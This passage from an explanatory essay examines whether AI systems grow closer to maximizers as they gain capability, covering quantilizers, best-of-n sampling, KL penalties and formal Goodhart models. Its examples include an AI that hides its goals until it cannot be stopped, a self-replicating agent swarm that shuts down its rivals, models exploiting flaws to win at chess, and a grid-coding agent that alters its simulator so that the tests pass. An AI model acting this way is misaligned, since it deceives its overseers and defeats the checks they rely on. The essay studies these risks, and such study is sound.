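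The margin also disappears on hard problems. If a person would find a working cancer drug once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q near one in a million to find one reliably. With q that small, the bound offers no protection against ruinous plans that are equally rare. Quantilizing helps only when good solutions are much more common than ruinous ones in the trusted source.

Long tasks cause a similar problem if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, quantilizing can make each action up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

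*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but received reward for leaning forwards. In another, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but received reward for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and were compared with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and agents trained to maximize the flawed reward.

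In all three games, the maximizing agents exploited the flaw and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitators, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games.

Carey also shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only when there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate a plan. If the proxy can underrate plans without limit as well as overrate them, imitation gives the best guarantee.

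### Keeping the best of many samples

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, has nearly the same guarantee. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its ordinary probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds how far this selection shifts the output distribution, using Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. The strictest of these measures is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability grows. Its bound is log n, so no output becomes more than n times as likely.

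Choosing the best of 100 draws is about as safe as quantilizing with q = 0.01. If one output in a million is ruinous, the developer selects a ruinous one at most once in 10,000 times. With a million draws, the chance of drawing at least one ruinous output is 63%, and the developer keeps it if the proxy ranks it first.

Drawing more samples and keeping the highest-scoring one doesn't always add optimization pressure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model, log n − (n − 1)/n, with the exact value, and finds cases where the exact value levels off while the formula keeps rising. For example, if a model gives its highest-scoring answer one time in ten, no number of draws can make that answer more than ten times as likely.

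Results can get worse long before the search finds anything ruinous. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises and then falls as n, the number of outputs sampled, grows. A developer can weaken the selection by choosing among the n outputs at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that this lets the developer control the trade-off between the score and the distance from the original model. But *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that it helped only modestly with robot-control models.

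### Why guided search is different

Both bounds apply to a system that finds rare plans by chance, but many search methods build them piece by piece.

Suppose a lock has a six-digit code. A burglar who tries codes at random needs about a million attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the burglar can work out one digit at a time and needs at most 60 attempts. So a system that looks at only a few options can still find a one-in-a-million option if feedback from each attempt guides the next. Reinforcement learning and AlphaZero's search both use feedback like this.

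Guided search can also reach plans that the trusted source would never produce. Carey proves that if an agent might take an action that the human demonstrators never take, its worst-case loss has no limit. When actions vary continuously, as the angle of a joint does, this result applies to any method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and likeness to human behaviour. A bonus for acting like a person is therefore not a substitute for quantilizing. But the worst-case loss has no limit because demonstrations give no information about actions that nobody demonstrated, and the proof doesn't show that such actions are usually harmful.

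A score can guide a search only if partial progress raises it. At the delivery firm, partial progress towards a schedule with no rest does raise the score, so even a crude search moves steadily towards that schedule. Half of a plan for making molecular smiley faces produces no extra smiles, so a search that starts from cheering people up and improves its plans a little at a time would probably never reach the full plan. But a system that understands chemistry could find it by working backwards from the goal of having as many smiles as possible, without needing any reward along the way.

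### Whether a language model resembles a quantilizer

A pretrained language model has learned to continue text that people wrote, so it looks like the trusted source that a quantilizer needs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train it to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. In the standard version, they also penalize it for KL divergence from the pretrained model. The ideal solution to that problem is

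π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is the probability the pretrained model gives to output y, r(y) is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a variant of best-of-n sampling comes provably close to this solution, so the comparison with a quantilizer has some mathematical basis.

If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by R, the formula makes any output at most e^(R/λ) times as likely. With R = 1 and λ = 0.2, that factor is about 148, roughly what a quantilizer with q = 0.007 would allow. With λ = 0.05, it is about 485 million, so the bound no longer guarantees that one-in-a-million outputs stay rare.

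A penalty on KL divergence doesn't itself limit how much more likely a particular output can become, because it restrains only an average over all outputs. Suppose training raises the probability of a ruinous output from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves everything else in proportion. The output has become 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.12 bits. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make an output at most 9% more likely. Training would favor such a change only if the proxy scored the ruinous output very highly, which can happen when the proxy hugely overrates a few outputs. KL penalties can therefore fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (when huge errors are not extremely rare).

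Reinforcement learning also changes the baseline, because after each update the next attempts come from the updated model. The effects of selection therefore accumulate. If each round made the favoured outputs up to ten times as likely, six rounds could multiply their probability by a million. PPO doesn't prevent this, because it limits each update relative to a recent version of the model. A penalty for moving away from the original pretrained model does limit the accumulation, if developers use one and make it strong enough.

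Even before any reinforcement learning, human text differs from human behaviour. It includes stories about sabotage and AI takeovers, which are harmless as fiction but would be harmful if an agent acted on them. The quantilizer bound takes as given how rare ruinous actions are in the baseline, but that rate is uncertain for a language model working as an agent. A model that stays close to its pretrained version probably gets some of a quantilizer's protection, but nobody can say how much without knowing that rate and how far training has moved the model.

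### Agents that aim for a target

An agent can also aim for a target instead of a minimum. Aspiration-based agents try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. Suppose someone asks such an agent to buy four apples on average from a market that sells them in packs of three. It buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. In longer tasks, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation, then chooses randomly between an action that would fall short and one that would overshoot, with the odds set to meet the target. If its model of the world is correct and the target is within reach, it hits the target exactly, on average.

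An agent can plan ahead and pursue a goal without maximizing anything, and a target, unlike a threshold, doesn't allow it to overshoot on average. But hitting a target on average isn't enough to make an agent safe. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with the odds set so that the expected temperature was right. The designers of aspiration-based agents want to use additional safety criteria to choose among the many ways of reaching a target.

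Even a modest goal can bring an agent into conflict with people. Suppose an agent wants a few trillion paperclips and no more, and people would try to shut it down if they learned of this. If they are likely to succeed, ordinary ways of making paperclips won't reach the target, and only plans that stop people from interfering will. The agent can choose such a plan without maximizing anything. One proposed answer is that the system should refuse any task that conflicts with what other people want, but it would then need a reliable way to identify those tasks.

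## The case that optimization pressure grows with capability

A quantilizer stays within a fixed distance of ordinary behaviour because its designers choose q and don't change it. Nobody sets such a limit for the systems that companies train and sell. Many defenders of the catastrophe argument grant that these systems are far from maximizing anything, but expect that to change as the systems improve. They give several independent reasons, some of which hold even if the network never ranks plans.

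### New options for an old goal

The smile-seeking AI behaved well while it was weak only because it had no other way to produce smiles. Yudkowsky calls this problem a context change. The best way for a weak system to achieve its goal is harmless, but a stronger system has more options, and the one that best achieves the same goal is terrible. Arbital's *Context disaster* tells a longer version as a fable. Once the AI controls some simple robots, it discovers tickling, and the programmers adjust its goal to exclude that. Later it reads Wikipedia and works out that heroin would produce far more of what its goal defines as happiness. It knows that the programmers would object and change its goal again, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it.

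The entry also gives a rough formal version. Let V be what people value, with V = 0 if they never switch the AI on, and let U be the AI's own goal. Π₁ is the set of plans open to the AI while it is weak, and Π₂ is the larger set open to it later. In a context change,

E[V | the plan in Π₁ that is best by U] > 0

E[V | the plan in Π₂ that is best by U] < 0

U is the same in both lines. If the AI already knows at the earlier stage that its plans will end badly for people, the entry calls this a treacherous turn, in which the AI deliberately hides its preferences.

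This is a reply to what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. Arbital compares such testing to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another. The samples give a statistical guarantee only about the barrel they came from, and likewise the test results give no such guarantee about a stronger AI with more options.

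The argument doesn't need a near-maximizer. Suppose a weak system can choose between two plans: good service, which produces 8 smiles a day, and jokes, which produce 5. Then it finds a third, heroin, which produces 100. A maximizer would switch to heroin at once, but even a system that picks plans at random, in proportion to their scores, would now pick heroin 88% of the time. If heroin produced only 9 smiles, that system would pick it 41% of the time. The argument needs a system that tends to choose higher-scoring plans, and new options that score far above the old ones. A network made only of habits doesn't meet the first condition, since it never scores unfamiliar plans.

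A mild case has come up in commercial training. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its models partly by deleting a feature from a working program and rewarding the model for rebuilding it so that the program's tests pass. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), the model found more sophisticated workarounds as it became more adept. It once reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to recover the description of a deleted function, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. A weaker model couldn't have read either file, so it would have had to write the code from scratch. Cursor gives no counts, so its account doesn't show whether such shortcuts became a larger share of the model's solutions.

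A more capable AI understands more and has more options. If it can learn about heroin from an encyclopedia, it can also learn that people don't want to be drugged. That knowledge would help a system that tries to do what people mean, but it doesn't make a system care what they want. The AI in the fable has the same knowledge and uses it to avoid alarming its programmers.

The fable does assume that the AI acquired its goal while it understood very little. A language model has read a great deal about what people want before anyone gives it a reward, so training could teach it to follow the intention just as easily as to count smiles. Training could also teach it to follow the grader, as the experiment with o3 suggests. Because the grader determines the reward, the updates favour following the grader whenever it disagrees with the intention, and favour neither if the two agree in every training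 case. Better understanding therefore helps most where the grading is accurate.

### Optimization outside the network

A system that isn't a maximizer might still start a strong optimization process. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagined how this could happen in a 2022 essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. The machine in the story is a text predictor with better intuition than any human, but it has the limits a worried engineer would want. It has no goals or memory, and it can do only the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time.

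Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way. This time the model writes a short program that works as follows:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model again, in a separate run, for code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs all of that code.

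The model could reach this answer without a hidden motive, just from the premises that language models can write simple programs and that running many of these programs would probably produce more paperclips.

In the story, the owner reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies weren't coordinating and proposed a fix. In that case, its code rebuilds the parent program, and copies spread to other computers on the local network. One branch begins to record its results in a database, finds that it is better organized than the others, and shuts them down. The model is no smarter than at the start, but the programs around it are now optimizing hard for paperclips.

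Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't solve the problem, because it recommends calling another model instead. When the owner asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because that puts dangerous tools within reach, and agents are the most accessible of them.

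One commenter objected that the essay starts from a high-level intuition and then presents it as an argument. The commenter's example was the claim that agency is "orthogonal" to optimization power, meaning that either can vary without the other, which the commenter called clearly false under any reasonable definitions. (The essay doesn't use those words, but another reader's summary of it does.)

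The objection is serious because nothing alarming happens in the story until the program has a goal, a way to act on it and a record of what worked. Before the database appears, the swarm just tries many ideas at once, with little guidance from earlier results. But the story shows that all three things can exist outside the network. Turner's argument about policy-gradient training can't rule this out because it only covers what happens inside the network.

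Developers now build such loops on purpose. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a model that summarizes its own work when it runs out of context space and then continues, repeating this several times if the task is hard. In course slides on how companies train language models, Lambert and Timbers list Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, as having an "Agent Swarm" of parallel agents that organize themselves. The people who run these loops choose the goal and can stop the program, as the owner in the story could, and little of the safety now comes from the network's own lack of goals.

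### Developers who select for performance

A network's developers care a great deal about its score, even if the network itself does not aim for a high one. The reply to Turner that pointed to capabilities researchers says they look for methods that earn high reward with little computing power and data, and that work across many kinds of task. If a method produces agents that give up easily, they look for a better method. The reply's author guessed that a network trained with Dreamer, a general and powerful reinforcement learning method, would look more like a reward maximizer in a maze than networks other researchers had trained for study, because Dreamer's developers had put more effort into performance.

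Developers also maintain optimization pressure as models improve. Once a model solves nearly all its training problems, most of its attempts earn the same reward, so training has little basis for reinforcing some attempts over others. Cursor reports that its model came to solve most of its problems during training, so the company selected and created harder ones as training went on. It also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version.

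Developers can also select for restraint, since customers don't want a coding agent that rewrites files they never mentioned. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 for what it calls effort calibration and used a method that corrects individual mistakes within a long task. The trainers insert a short hint where the model went wrong, see how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and train the model to behave that way without the hint. The earlier Composer 1.5 learned to answer easy questions quickly and to think about hard ones until it had found "a satisfying answer", which is close to Simon's description of satisficing.

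Whether this offsets the selection for performance depends on how well developers can measure restraint. They can learn within minutes whether a program works by running a test suite. Restraint is harder to measure. Cursor says that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style and effort calibration well, and users notice those qualities every day. It is much harder to select against harm that falls on someone other than the customer, or that appears only when a model has far more freedom than it had in testing. Any measure of restraint is also a proxy, so selecting for it can produce models that are restrained mainly when someone is checking.

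### An argument from imperfect training

Critics say that training doesn't produce systems that maximize their objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, agree, and they treat this as a reason for alarm. They give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective its developers specified, and they argue that it fails in every realistic case. Their evidence is a standard way of dividing up a model's shortfall:

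L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

L is the model's loss on the situations it will meet in the world, so a lower L means a better model. Suppose a network has to recognize insects in photographs, and that the best possible rule would get 1% of real photographs wrong, the best network of the chosen size 2%, the network of that size that best fits the training photographs 5%, and the network that training produces 6%.

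- The approximation error is 1 point, the cost of using a network of limited size.
- The estimation error is 3 points, the cost of learning from a limited sample of photographs.
- The optimization error is 1 point, the cost of stopping before reaching the best fit to that sample.

Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimization error can be. The network that best fits the sample is not always the best on new cases, so developers often stop training early and accept a slightly worse fit. If the delivered network got 4% wrong, its optimization error would be −1 point. The total still can't be negative, and nobody expects it to be zero, so their conclusion holds. Correcting the mistake even strengthens their case for limits, because early stopping is a familiar situation in which less optimization gives a better result.

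They give estimation error a special role because it changes which features the model learns to detect. If most training photographs show insects on leaves, the network may learn to recognize leaves rather than insects. The objective is also misspecified, since it was only a proxy for what the developers wanted. Developers therefore can't reliably install any goal, including a goal of not seeking power or not resisting correction.

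Maier and colleagues then apply Goodhart's law, using theorems in which the outcome depends on how common huge proxy errors are compared with huge true values. In the worst outcome, further optimization of the proxy lowers the true objective. They call this a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Nobody can write down the true objective mathematically, so nobody can say in advance when further optimization will start to lower it. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the size of models. To argue that a worsening objective leads to a loss of human control, they also assume that capable agents will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

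Maier and colleagues don't measure the errors of any real proxy, and not knowing how common huge errors are is no evidence that they are common. Omitting many dimensions doesn't necessarily make huge errors common either, because many small, independent errors mostly cancel out and very rarely add up to a huge one. Huge errors become common if a single dimension can go enormously wrong or if many go wrong together. Setting a safety margin also requires some idea of where the danger begins, which Maier and colleagues say nobody can have. Developers could still set a cautious limit near the level of optimization they have already tried without disaster, but they would be judging from experience rather than deriving the limit from the theorems.

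The division into errors also partly supports the critics. Approximation error and optimization error keep a model away from the maximum of the proxy as well as from the developers' goal. But developers spend enormous sums to reduce these two errors with larger networks and longer training, and more data reduces the estimation error. None of this spending corrects the misspecification. This may be the best reason in their paper for expecting optimization pressure to grow, although they present the errors mainly as a source of wrong goals.

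### How fast the computing power is growing

None of these arguments includes an estimate of how fast optimization pressure grows with capability. The closest available figures are for the computing power that developers use for reinforcement learning and for each task a model performs.

Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model, and used more computing power after pretraining than the pretraining had taken. This is one company's account of one coding model. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that growth on this scale can last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing at the time of use typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He thinks the recent increases were possible only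 because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, replies that the data behind such estimates are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Returns also flatten. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a model's score as an S-shaped function of the computing power C spent on reinforcement learning:

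R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before this training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, the model reaches 40% at C_mid, about 56% with ten times as much compute and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. If a score has a ceiling like this, the optimization pressure from extra training may have one too.

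But the ceiling is specific to one model and one training recipe. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models that predicted text better after pretraining consistently scored higher after reinforcement learning, and that in its smallest models, text-prediction performance also predicted the fitted ceiling. The 2025 paper advises developers to favour choices that raise the ceiling, A, over choices that only make training more efficient. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears so late that most training runs with limited computing budgets never reach it.

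The pattern is similar for compute used when a model runs. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On cybersecurity tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task that the best current models could complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

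Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that returns diminished and scores eventually plateaued for models from every half-year he examined, although the token count at which scores peaked generally rose over time. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, scores levelled off within the usual budget for every model AISI tested. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If that is right, longer search puts more optimization pressure on goals with a quick, clear test than on vague ones such as making people happy.

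A larger token budget doesn't necessarily mean stronger selection. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that the cost of running models can rise just because they are taking on larger tasks. A model that writes a program ten times as long may use ten times as many tokens without comparing more alternatives. In AISI's data, the tokens a task requires rise roughly in proportion to the time it would take a person. Independent parallel attempts are easier to interpret, because they add selection only if something chooses among them.

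The research group Forethought uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a system's ability to keep improving when it gets more computing power than it ever had in training. It expects better coordination between agents to strengthen this ability, and it thinks the ability makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. Such a system can go through a context change without retraining, just because someone gives it more computing power.

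### Which part of the score the pressure falls on

A proxy score can rise because the true objective rises or because the proxy's error does. The defenders' argument works only if growing capability puts more pressure on the error, and that doesn't follow from growing computing power. A better programmer, for example, can game a test more easily but can also write a correct program more easily.

Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software after inferring that they couldn't win by legal play. A model strong enough to win would have had less reason to cheat, so on a fixed task the pressure to exploit flaws might fall as capability rises. But when developers replace solved problems with harder ones, as Cursor did, they repeatedly put the model back in situations where honest work may fail but a shortcut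 may succeed.

Whether greater capability makes matters worse therefore depends on which route to a high score becomes easier faster. Researchers can't determine that from total computing power. They need experiments in which they keep a flawed proxy fixed, make the model more capable or optimize it harder, and measure the true objective separately.

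## How close to the maximum harm begins: the mathematical models

In a mathematical model, the researcher defines both the true objective and the proxy, and so can work out what happens to the true objective as a system increases the proxy. People sometimes cite such models as proof that optimizing an imperfect goal ends badly. How much each model supports the third premise depends on whether it assumes that the system reaches the exact maximum and whether it shows where harm begins.

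### Omitted features in the limit

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published one of these models in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticizes it in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026).

The model describes each state of the world by a list of numbers called features, such as how much happiness or beauty there is. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and raising any feature uses up some of a limited resource, which restricts the feasible combinations. The true objective can depend on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them and goes up whenever one of those goes up. Optimization is any sequence of feasible states that approaches the highest feasible proxy score.

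Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a sequence settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free up some of the budget without changing the proxy. Using that budget on a feature the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been the maximum.

This is a stricter version of Russell's remark that optimizers "often" push omitted variables to extremes. In the model they always do, because it assumes that every feature uses up part of the budget. That assumption holds for the delivery drivers' rest but not for the colour of the vans.

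The proof concerns the exact maximum. A system that stops earlier leaves some of the profitable trades unmade. Because the functions are continuous, a system that gets close enough to the maximum must also push the omitted features close to their minimum, but how close it must get varies from case to case. Neth acknowledges that the result holds only in the long run, and that nobody can give a rate without further assumptions about the path optimization takes. He still thinks it would be foolish to count on proxies failing only after we are all dead.

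### When losing an omitted feature does harm

Pushing a feature to its minimum is harmful only if the feature matters enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell try to guarantee that it does with a condition called compactness. For any level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and within the budget must be closed and bounded when the features' lower limits are ignored. Roughly, you can't keep going in any direction forever without exceeding the budget or dropping below that level.

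They prove that compactness is equivalent to the following claim. For any proxy and any level of true value, however low, there is an omitted feature such that, if that feature could fall far enough, optimization would eventually push true value down to that level and keep it there.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak because it includes the words "if that feature could fall far enough", and in the actual world the feature may have a floor that stops the damage early. He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible value. Suppose true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, rescaled with an S-shaped curve to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaling doesn't change how states are ranked, and maximizing happiness alone is still a mistake, but compactness no longer holds.

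Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best by the true objective, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy never gives the best feasible result, although it may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Actual Balance holds if a department whose papers had no significance would be worse than the present one, no matter how many papers it published.

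Actual Balance is plausible in cases like this, but it assumes much of the conclusion. It stipulates that losing the feature entirely would be worse than the status quo. The theorem adds only that full optimization loses the feature entirely. Neither condition implies a catastrophe, since "worse than the status quo" could mean slightly worse.

### Where harm starts with two features

Neth illustrates the model with two features, x (say, happiness) and y (beauty). True value is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the budget requires

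2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The proxy counts only x, which can reach about 4.25 if y falls to 0, so the total is then also about 4.25. Maximizing the proxy is therefore a slight improvement if the world starts at (2, 2), where the total is 4, but makes things worse if it starts at (3, 3), where the total is 6.

Neth doesn't calculate where between the start and the maximum the harm begins, but we can calculate it from his numbers if we assume that y always stays as high as the budget allows. Starting from (3, 3), true value falls back to 6 when x + y = 6 and 2^x + 2^y = 20, so x = 4 and y = 2. The table gives the results for three starting points, and for a world that isn't one of Neth's, in which true value is x times y and the budget is x + y ≤ 10.

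| True value and budget | Start | Value at start | Value drops below its start once x passes | As a share of the largest possible x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y, with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 | (2, 2) | 4 | never | – |
| x + y, with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 | (3, 3) | 6 | 4.00 | 94% |
| x + y, with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 | (3.3, 3.3) | 6.6 | 3.55 | 84% |
| xy, with x + y ≤ 10 | (4.8, 4.8) | 23.04 | 6.40 | 64% |

So the same kind of proxy can be harmless all the way to the maximum, harmful only near it, or harmful well before it. This depends partly on how good the world already is. If the world is far below its best, there is slack that an optimizer can use without sacrificing anything valuable. Every further step in x is a loss once the world is at its best.

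How far a system can push x before it does harm also depends on the shape of the trade-off between x and y. In Neth's world, gains in x require larger sacrifices of y towards the end. At (4, 2), a little more x takes away about four times as much y, and in the final corner it takes away 19 times as much. A system that got to 90% of the largest possible x would leave true value at about 6.4, still better than the 6 it started from at (3, 3). In the other world, x and y always trade one for one, but the product is high only when both are fairly high. A system that got to 90% there would reduce true value from 23 to 9. Whether someone thinks that only a near-maximizer is dangerous will therefore depend on which world they picture.

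The percentages are easy to misread because they depend on where the scale begins. The system that starts at (3.3, 3.3) is already at 78% of the largest possible x, so it reaches a threshold of 84% after covering only about a quarter of the remaining distance to the maximum.

The calculation also assumes that the optimizer preserves as much y as it can. The proxy does not reward preserving y, so an optimizer that takes no care to do so could cause harm from its first step. Actual Balance allows for this possibility.

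In what Neth calls chill optimization, people let a system push the proxy up, watch whether things are getting better or worse, and stop it when they get worse. From (3, 3), true value peaks when x is at 78% of its maximum and falls back to its starting level at 94%, so an attentive observer has some time to react. But people often can't tell whether true value is falling, and the effects may be delayed. The system must also move in small steps, because a jump straight from (3, 3) to the corner would give no warning. A switch from cheering people up to making molecular faces would be such a jump.

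### A proxy that carries too little information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, rather than objectives that score actions directly, such as how closely the agent imitates a person. Their model works as follows:

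1. A true reward r* gives every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1.
2. The designer conveys something about r*, for example through written rules or a set of human ratings, and this fixes a proxy reward r̂.
3. The agent learns exactly how its environment responds to every policy, and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between two benchmarks, V₀ and V̄. V₀ is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the best average result when a fully informed agent maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of a random network, for example, might rearrange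 the whole world. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is far above it.

Their main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must carry:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. The KL term is the divergence between two weighted coins, one with probability V† of landing heads and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the random-network case. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

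The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If all outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 boxes and only one box will turn out to be open, the agent takes the outcome in that box that the proxy ranks highest. For the result to be safe whichever box is open, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in every box. It must therefore contain information about 1,000 outcomes, although the agent will use only one. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes long enough that the agent can expect to find an attainable one on it.

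Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now has fewer small outages but a serious risk of a very large one.

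The bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million. The KL term is then about 4 bits and the bound about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which isn't much for a set of human ratings. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent (a complete history of prompts, data and logs) might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

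But the KL term depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, picking one out takes about 40 bits, however long its description is. Terabytes are necessary only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. They may be that rare if an outcome is any possible sequence of camera images, since nearly all such sequences are noise. But then one simple rule, that the images should keep looking like the real world, would exclude almost all the bad outcomes.

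The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule because it assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups. A designer who knows the value of one outcome in a group knows the value of them all, but still learns nothing about other groups. In practice, though, someone who learns that a plan is bad because it kills people has learned something about every other plan that kills people. Both versions also assume that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable.

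The theorem applies to an agent that picks the exact best policy by the proxy and knows its environment perfectly. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that comes within 1% of the best, or even one that takes the second-best policy. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy the network with its weights frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it. The paper leaves the question of which conditions make such a system safe for future work.

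They also prove a result about weaker optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent chooses among policies at random, with probabilities P that maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, the agent follows P₀ and gets V₀. The theorem shows that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero let the agent do better than V₀. The theorem assumes only that the uninformed policies sometimes perform differently.

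The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As λ increases from zero, true value initially rises at a rate proportional to how much the baseline policies vary in true value. A small amount of pressure therefore helps, but the initial rate doesn't determine how far λ can rise before the benefit disappears. Some proxies have no safe level of pressure. If the designer accidentally reversed the sign of the true reward in the same proxy, any pressure would reduce true value. So Marklund and colleagues show that at least one proxy has a useful level of optimization, and that exact maximization is catastrophic under their assumptions, but they don't locate the boundary between the two.

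### Errors with heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, do without exact maximization. They write the proxy score as

M = G + ξ

where G is an option's true value and ξ is the proxy's error. Optimizing means keeping only the options whose proxy score is in some top fraction and choosing among them, much as a quantilizer does. The model can therefore show what happens after one bit of selection, ten bits or any other amount.

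An option with a very high score has either a very high true value or a very large error, and which is more likely depends on the tails of their distributions. Under a normal distribution, values far from the average are so rare that one huge error is much less likely than a fairly large error combined with a fairly high true value. Under a power law, the chance of an error falls slowly as the size of the error grows, and beyond some point nearly every extreme score comes from a huge error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases, always assuming that the error is independent of the true value.

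| True value | Error | As selection gets stronger, average true value |
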